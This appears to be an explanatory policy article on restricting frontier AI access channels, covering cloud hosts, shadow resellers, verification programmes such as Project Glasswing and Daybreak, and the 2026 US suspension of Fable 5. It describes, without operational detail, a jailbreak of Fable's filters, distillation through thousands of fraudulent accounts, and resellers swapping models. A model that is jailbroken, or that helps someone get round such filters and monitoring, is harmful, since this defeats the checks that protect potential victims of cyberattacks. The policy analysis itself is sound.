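# Licensed access points and limits on the number of channels for frontier AI

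## What does it mean to limit the channels for frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Few users have their own copy. Most send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model on its computers and sends back the answers. An access channel is any route by which a user can run a model, such as the developer's own service, a cloud host that rents the model out, a reseller, or a copy on the user's own machine.

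Most frontier models have several channels. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists five for Claude Fable 5.2, which the US developer designated in November 2026: its own applications, its platform for programmers, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Mythos 5.2, designated the same day, is available only to trusted partners, meaning organisations that Anthropic has approved to use it.

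In that case the developer chose the outlets, but a state could choose them instead. It could require every outlet to hold a permit and obey conditions, making each a licensed access point. It could also fix the number of outlets (a channel cap) or make one body, probably itself, the only lawful supplier of every developer's models (a distribution monopoly).

The reason to consider limiting the channels is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break into a system as readily as it helps the owner repair it. A model with expert knowledge of biology and chemistry might help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation, and leave out the safeguards.

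### Following one request

Suppose someone pastes in the code of a company's login page and asks the model for a way past the password check. A security tester hired by the company would send the same request as a thief, and the channel determines who judges which of them is asking.

On its own service, a developer can read requests, block them with automatic filters, and close accounts. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for its covered models for at least 30 days, arguing that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. For example, one question about a login page means little, but four hundred in a week, each about a different company's page, would be suspicious. Some business customers are temporarily exempt from the storage, but the live filters still apply to them.

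The same request could also go through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS staff operate, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the prompts, and AWS polices use itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, its staff may read whatever the filters flag, and it can suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

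The developer still has some control over this channel, because it sets the terms on which the host may offer the model. Anthropic's terms include human review, and AWS's *Data retention* explains that a customer whose account forbids it gets an error message instead of an answer. Such terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to let their prompts leave Amazon and be stored by Anthropic for 30 days. AWS now calls that setting legacy and shares nothing with developers. Three days after the launch, Anthropic cited a US export control directive and asked AWS to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every user, which closed the channel to honest customers as well as dishonest ones. Fable 5 later returned.

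A reseller is another company between the programmer and the model's developer. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and by default it stores no prompts, only facts about each request such as its length. It screens the traffic in transit for child sexual abuse material, and on certain routes it or the model's provider may keep the text to prevent abuse. What the developer knows about the programmer depends on what the reseller forwards. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one method, in which the customer attaches a code that marks all requests from the same person without revealing who the person is.

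Other resellers have no permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" in the code behind 187 research papers. These services sell access to well-known models on the seller's own credentials, often in countries where the developer refuses to sell. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The developer may see only the seller's account, and the buyer cannot tell which model is answering. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with answers typical of the real one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of a set of medical questions right through Google but about 37% through the three sellers, so a thief who buys there may get a worse tool than he paid for. A failed check does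 not prove that a seller swapped the model, and nobody has tested the other 14 services in this way.

Cutting off such a seller is hard. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and outside clouds, and replace each account as soon as Anthropic bans it. It also reports that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories and had its own reasons to publish them.

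The last stop is the application. If the programmer works in a coding tool built on someone else's model, the tool's maker can see the request and refuse it, and the model's developer sees the maker as its customer. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can suspend an application's entire organisation if it sends enough suspicious traffic. If the application sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can instead suspend the one user, after a human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them, so a single thief using a tool that doesn't send them could get it suspended for everyone.

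A developer can also cut off an application entirely. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor on 12 November, because it did not trust the new owner to keep to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI never did so, and in December the two companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections over how the tool may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

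### Weights and structured access

All of this control depends on the model staying on somebody else's computer. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. If the programmer runs such a model at home, the request stays on his own computer, and he has no account that anyone could close. The model may still refuse, since it may have been trained to, but he can retrain it until it stops refusing.

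The developer also can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that hosting sites can make a model harder to find by deleting their copies. But the copies already on people's machines keep working. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns that unsafe models could spread worldwide "with no way to retract them". *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) therefore asks developers to take the most care over the kinds of access they could not later withdraw. How dangerous the downloadable models are depends on how far they trail the best closed ones.

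The alternative is usually called structured access, a term from Shevlane (2022), *Structured Access*. It lets people use a model without giving them a copy of the file. Shevlane thought that developers who tried to manage risk by publishing some information and hiding the rest would fail, because users would know either too little to run the system at all or enough to do anything with it. He gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to produce offensive text. The researchers published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Some users couldn't get it to work, but others found substitute code online and had the complete system.

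Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls set who may use the model, for what purposes and how much. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI approved users, allowed some purposes, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version of it. Distillation attacks the second kind of control by giving the copier a separate set of weights that the rules don't cover. Shevlane suggested a quota on the number of queries, but this works less well against a customer with thousands of accounts.

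He wrote mainly for developers, who were then making these choices alone. But he also suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and decide access by common standards, which governments might set. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access that regulators would run. Structured access becomes a system of licensed access points once a regulator decides who may open an outlet and on what conditions.

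### Available and accessible

People long described these choices as points on a single line from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. By 2025, Solaiman and her co-authors thought this line left out an important distinction between availability and access. A model is available once its developer has released it in some form, but it is accessible only to people who can use it, which requires money, hardware, usable software, and a model that performs well on their task and in their language.

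Whether a model's weights are available can be a poor guide to how many people can use it. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open-weight model, on Meta's licence terms. But Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running it required at least eight high-end processors, which cost around $200,000 in early 2025, not including the servers. ChatGPT's weights are secret, yet anyone who can type can use it. In a 2025 talk on *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman mentioned the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on New Year's Day after working through his plan with ChatGPT. She blamed the ease of the interface more than the model behind it.

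This changes what counts as a channel. A downloadable model that is too large for almost anyone to run becomes easy to use once a company hosts it on a website, so a regulator who counted only the outlets for closed models would miss many channels. Small models don't need a host, and Solaiman and colleagues note that reduced versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 can run on a personal computer. Closing an outlet therefore seldom makes a model unavailable. Users then need more money, skill or patience to get it, and those with the least of these drop out first, whatever they wanted the model for.

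### Four decisions

Restricting access to a model involves at least four decisions: who may supply it, how many suppliers there may be, who may buy it, and which capabilities each buyer gets. The literature on model access has mostly dealt with the last two. Kembery and colleagues, for instance, classify access by which part of the model is offered, how people may use it, and which group receives it, but not by the number of suppliers.

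Heron is a hypothetical model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Each of the four ways to regulate it below is strict on one decision and lax on the other three.

| Policy | Who may supply Heron | Number of suppliers | Who may buy | What buyers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licence | Firms that pass a state security inspection | No limit; forty firms pass | Anyone with a bank card | Everything |
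| Cap of two | Any firm, until the places are full | Two | Anyone with a bank card | Everything |
| Customer checks | Any firm | No limit | People who prove their identity and purpose | Everything |
| Split versions | Any firm | No limit | Anyone with a bank card | A version that refuses to write attacks; approved security teams get the full one |

The cap of two might stop nobody, although it sounds the most severe, because two outlets can serve a hundred million customers and both will sell to the thief. Under the strict licence, forty well-guarded outlets will also sell to him. Customer checks, known in banking as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, at least require him to identify himself, but because any firm is free to sell, he can look for the one with the least careful checks. The split versions can work without identifying him, but only if the public version still refuses when he rephrases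 his request and no approved team lends him its login.

Existing arrangements mix these kinds of limit. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public and keeps Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic therefore restricts who can buy its most capable model, but distributes the public one through five outlets. OpenAI ties approval for its cybersecurity programme to a particular organisation, project and model, so a customer cannot call the strongest model just by knowing its name. Neither company's arrangement caps the number of channels. A state that wanted such a cap would have to decide separately whom the permitted outlets may serve and what they may offer.

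Any estimate of the policy's effect would also have to include a guess about what the thief does after a refusal. He might give up, or he might go to a shadow reseller, an open-weight model or a seller in another country. Moving misuse from one place to another in this way is called displacement. Gambling regulators, who have a similar problem with unlicensed betting sites, track "channelisation", the share of all use that passes through licensed channels. For frontier AI, the question is whether fewer and better-guarded outlets would reduce total misuse or mostly move it to unmonitored places, and how much legitimate use would be lost.

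## How do developers restrict access to their strongest models?

Developers themselves set up the main programmes that now restrict access. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic therefore offered the model first to organisations that would repair such flaws.

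Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, and they could reach the model through its service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity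 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic said in the same June announcement that it had not yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product for research, attributed the release to greater confidence in the guardrails.

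The two statements are easier to reconcile because Fable 5's safeguards are less precise than Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic had aimed for strong safeguards that would stop attackers without stopping defenders, but Fable 5's block security work that could serve either side. When its filters detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic put such cases at under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, and said its testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that reliably defeats the safeguards.

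Mythos 5, released on the same day, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. It went to the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a set of scientific tasks, so the public may lose little outside the most sensitive fields. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published only the Mythos scores, so those scores don't show how much ability the filters remove.

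As with the split versions of Heron, a thief who gets past the public model's filters has the use of the restricted one.

### From lists to applications

Anthropic chose which organisations could join Glasswing. On 6 October 2026, it moved those members into an expanded scheme that anyone with a paid account can apply to join, at one of three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems and writing the tools for them. Specialized Access, the level given to Glasswing members, is for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews applicants for that level with the US government.

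In April, Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 organisations because it thought wider access was too dangerous. By the end of the year, a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a monthly subscription could apply for a version of it and hope for an answer in two days. The price had also dropped from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The freelancer's version still refuses more requests than the version for professional attack teams, and Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level of access.

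OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April it was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). It then added stricter levels as its models improved. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

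Blue removes the filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general models, but it does little to change the models' trained tendency to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or chain several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

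OpenAI wrote that test itself, and it measures how often the model responds, not how good its responses are. The results on skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but the general model did better on a harder one with a standard limit on the number of steps. The general model was also better at finding and reporting flaws. Red users mainly got a model that would do the work, and it was only sometimes more skilful.

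OpenAI tightened the rules further with GPT-6 Astra. It had delayed the model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Ordinary customers can now use Astra with standard safeguards, and Blue approval alone doesn't change them. OpenAI reduces Astra's refusals only inside organisations approved for Red. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red to be switched on for the request itself, and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest security model, requires another approval on top of Red.

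In August, OpenAI described both its Blue and Red tiers as open to individuals. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though some individuals hold it as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but not on the newest ones. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model, but not for offensive work.

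Developers also restrict access to biology models. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for selected business customers in the United States, and named Amgen and Moderna among the companies it was working with. To be admitted, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

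OpenAI now divides access to GPT-Rosalind into tiers. According to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier offers an older model for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Only the Research tier includes the newest version, which is so far available only to a limited set of organisations. Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos, and Google also restricted the first release of its Gemini 4 Argon model.

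| Programme | Who can get in | Main checks | What approval adds | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Anthropic's choice of partners; security requirements | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, secure logins | Mythos for malware analysis and checking flaws | Anthropic, the three clouds (Amazon Bedrock only with an exemption), some outside applications |
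| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same, plus proof of testing work and background checks | Authorised attacks and attack tools | As for Defense Access, on business accounts only |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same controls and more, plus review with the US government | Testing of critical systems such as power grids | As for Red Team Access, but no outside applications |
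| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models | ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's API; GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | As for Blue; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Security models; fewer refusals on Astra | ChatGPT, Codex, OpenAI's API; GPT-5.6-Cyber on Bedrock |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organisations; university labs in the US | Research purpose, misuse controls, security | Biology models | ChatGPT, Codex, and the API with separate approval; not Bedrock |

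Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving outside customers without permission is one ground for removal. A team that puts more people on Red Team Access than its limit allows loses that access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak gives no procedure for withdrawing approval, but business applicants accept separate OpenAI contract terms that govern their access. Users can also lose access when a developer retires a model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and its users will have to move to whichever security model they are approved for.

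### A hospital applies

Suppose a hospital's security team finds a flaw in the server that holds its patient records and wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it. The public Claude models will review the code and suggest a repair, but may refuse to test the flaw. The team decides to apply to Anthropic.

A hospital should ask for Defense Access. Anthropic says that this level suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access. An owner or administrator of the hospital's account must submit a single application with the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and a description of its security work. The person applying needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

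The hospital then attests that its staff log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it needs a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys. It also agrees to let Anthropic retain its data, unless it already has an exemption. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

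Once a hospital with an Enterprise plan is approved, an administrator still has to give particular staff access. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets access automatically, so the billing department has the same relaxed safeguards as the security team. If the hospital uses Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval.

To test its defences by attacking them, the hospital would need Red Team Access, which has a much longer application. It would have to show that it has a security programme (a current security certificate would do), name the testing team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It would also have to provide its listing in a sector registry and some evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and attest to background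 checks and to controls on staff devices and network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says demand is slowing reviews. If the hospital hires outside testers, the testing firm applies instead.

A hospital could do all of this and still be refused. In October, the reasons for refusal listed by Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. So the same hospital might be accepted in one country and refused in another. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

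These checks vary in strength. Someone using a stolen identity has to pass a photo check, but the hospital vouches for its own login security. Anthropic partly makes up for this by retaining data, which lets it look for misuse after it has approved someone.

### Why defenders first?

In 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", in which defenders would get powerful models before everyone else, or in a more capable form. The argument is that attackers can use a flaw only until someone repairs it, so if defenders search the world's software first and fix what they find, attackers who later get an equally good model will find fewer flaws. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. On this view, a restricted release gives defenders a head start that loses its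 value as similar models spread.

This also explains why Anthropic began with the makers of widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even if it has never heard of Mythos. But the update doesn't fix the booking system that a hospital's own staff wrote.

Anthropic reports that its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges, and three critical flaws in a popular database. The model also found two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google has released a fix.

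But these figures mostly count flaws found, while the head start depends on how many are fixed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching them. A published fix can also show attackers where to look on machines that don't have it yet. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw. A hospital that installs updates once a month could be worse off for a while if attackers get a similar model before it installs a fix. The published figures don't show how often this happens, because they don't measure attacks prevented or caused.

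The argument also supports a wider release than these programmes first allowed. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Each new user adds an account that a thief could steal, so the developer has to weigh the flaws an extra defender would fix against the chance of letting in an attacker.

### Lists of buyers and limits on outlets

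None of these programmes fixes the number of outlets. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users apply within each organisation, and the company has not announced a limit on how many organisations may join. An approved customer can use Mythos through several cloud platforms and some outside applications.

Checks on buyers can still close a channel. Anthropic limits its programme on Amazon Bedrock to organisations exempt from data retention because, it says, Bedrock does not yet support human review of automatic safety flags, which the programme normally requires. AWS says its own staff review flagged traffic to Fable 5, so the two companies may mean different things by "review". Bedrock lost most of this business because it couldn't meet the review requirement, but any number of hosts that did meet it could take part.

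The developers do license some outlets. Ordinary Daybreak customers may not resell their access or build it into a product, but since June 2026 a separate partner programme has let approved security companies use OpenAI's models in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* names the consultancy Accenture as one such partner.

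Anthropic approves each service or product separately and requires a named company officer to sign off on it. A security firm may use Mythos to examine a hospital's systems if the firm's own staff operate the model and the hospital receives only the finished report. The firm may also apply to sell a defensive tool that uses Mythos, if customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This is close to a system of licensed access points, except that the developer issues the licenses instead of a state.

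These outlets mostly sell results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when a user receives only a patch or an alert and can't steer the model. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, works this way. A hospital on an Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan its booking system without joining the verification programme, and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The same list would help a thief who had stolen the booking system's code, so even this kind of outlet has to check whose code it is scanning.

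## How far does the US government decide who gets access?

Anthropic and OpenAI run these programmes, but in 2026 US officials began to influence who got access and when. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its partners and the government.

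The government's established role was testing. Gizmodo describes the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the main federal unit for this work. CAISI examines new models before release and gives the public some information about their abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements with the department, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

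### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about defending computers against hackers, but Section 3 deals with access to models.

Section 3(a) requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting other officials. Agencies may share results with developers, so a developer might learn how its model did while its customers and competitors do not. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was bad at hacking would not count as a covered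 frontier model.

Under Section 3(b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for secrecy and intellectual property. It may also work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

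The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, wants to give it to a few banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government could have it from 30 January. The order doesn't set how long the banks-only stage lasts, so the public could get the model three months after the government does, even though the government's review takes only one month.

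Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits this provision to David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, who feared "regulatory capture", in which the largest companies control the rules meant for them.

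This clause limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a company that officials leave off a partner list cannot use the order as grounds to sue.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order expands voluntary oversight but does not establish formal licensing. It lists ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a big developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models would also attract hackers.

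The order is also meant to widen access for defenders. Section 2(c) directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The section doesn't specify how a hospital would request a covered model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. An unnamed administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that imposed export controls on both models.

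Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported that Anthropic would need a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, and would face financial and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

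Anthropic says the order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. For example, a request from a hospital in Ohio includes the hospital's account details but not the user's nationality. If the user was a French doctor, Anthropic could have broken the order by answering her. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, on every channel.

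The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, which is its main cloud backer and one of its outlets, and said the report was about Fable. The difference matters because only Fable was on sale to the public.

The Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix it. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If this is right, the technique would have given an attacker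 nothing that a weaker model couldn't provide.

A real bypass of Fable's filters can still do little harm, because the filters also block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. Someone who gets past the outer edge of this margin may only get help debugging some code. Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category and did not consider it a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. But it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry thought the facts justified the government's action, according to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

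The official who spoke to Axios gave a broader reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. This applies the head-start argument behind Glasswing to federal agencies, and it could justify a delay even if the Amazon report was trivial. It is a weaker argument for restricting Fable in particular, because the government left GPT-5.5 on sale, and Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report.

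The order in which the models returned fits this broader reason better. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, while Fable stayed offline, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but releasing it first put defenders ahead of the public, as Glasswing had.

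The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. It came back first on Anthropic's own services, and the three clouds had to wait. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed four:

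- to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic presented its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which of them the government demanded.

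The dispute showed that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on ease of use, since anyone can ask a model to fix code.

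### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Mythos returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to a small group of customers at the government's request. OpenAI did not name the customers, but the Associated Press put their number at roughly 20.

It is unclear how much power officials had over that list. The Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model. OpenAI's own announcement, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which leaves open whether officials could remove names from the list.

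OpenAI's reluctance is better documented. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI said that Sol didn't cross its own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. No public order required the company to wait. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

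The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, so officials were helping to decide who got GPT-5.6 before they had finished writing the rules. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents several AI companies, responded that there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company without a law authorizing it to do so.

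Some investors and executives objected less to government involvement than to its unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build a business while the rules kept changing. Dan Shipper, who runs a company that sells AI subscriptions, thought the government's involvement was very important, provided it balanced safety against broad access.

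### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, as the June order had called for. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks them, and helps decide which to repair first. Many companies now use AI to search the same software for flaws, and a clearinghouse can stop them from duplicating each other's work. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle with companies that volunteer.

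Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that officials were taking over choosing which companies could use the newest models. One source also told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. By this account, Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's agreement before adding partners to Glasswing or Daybreak.

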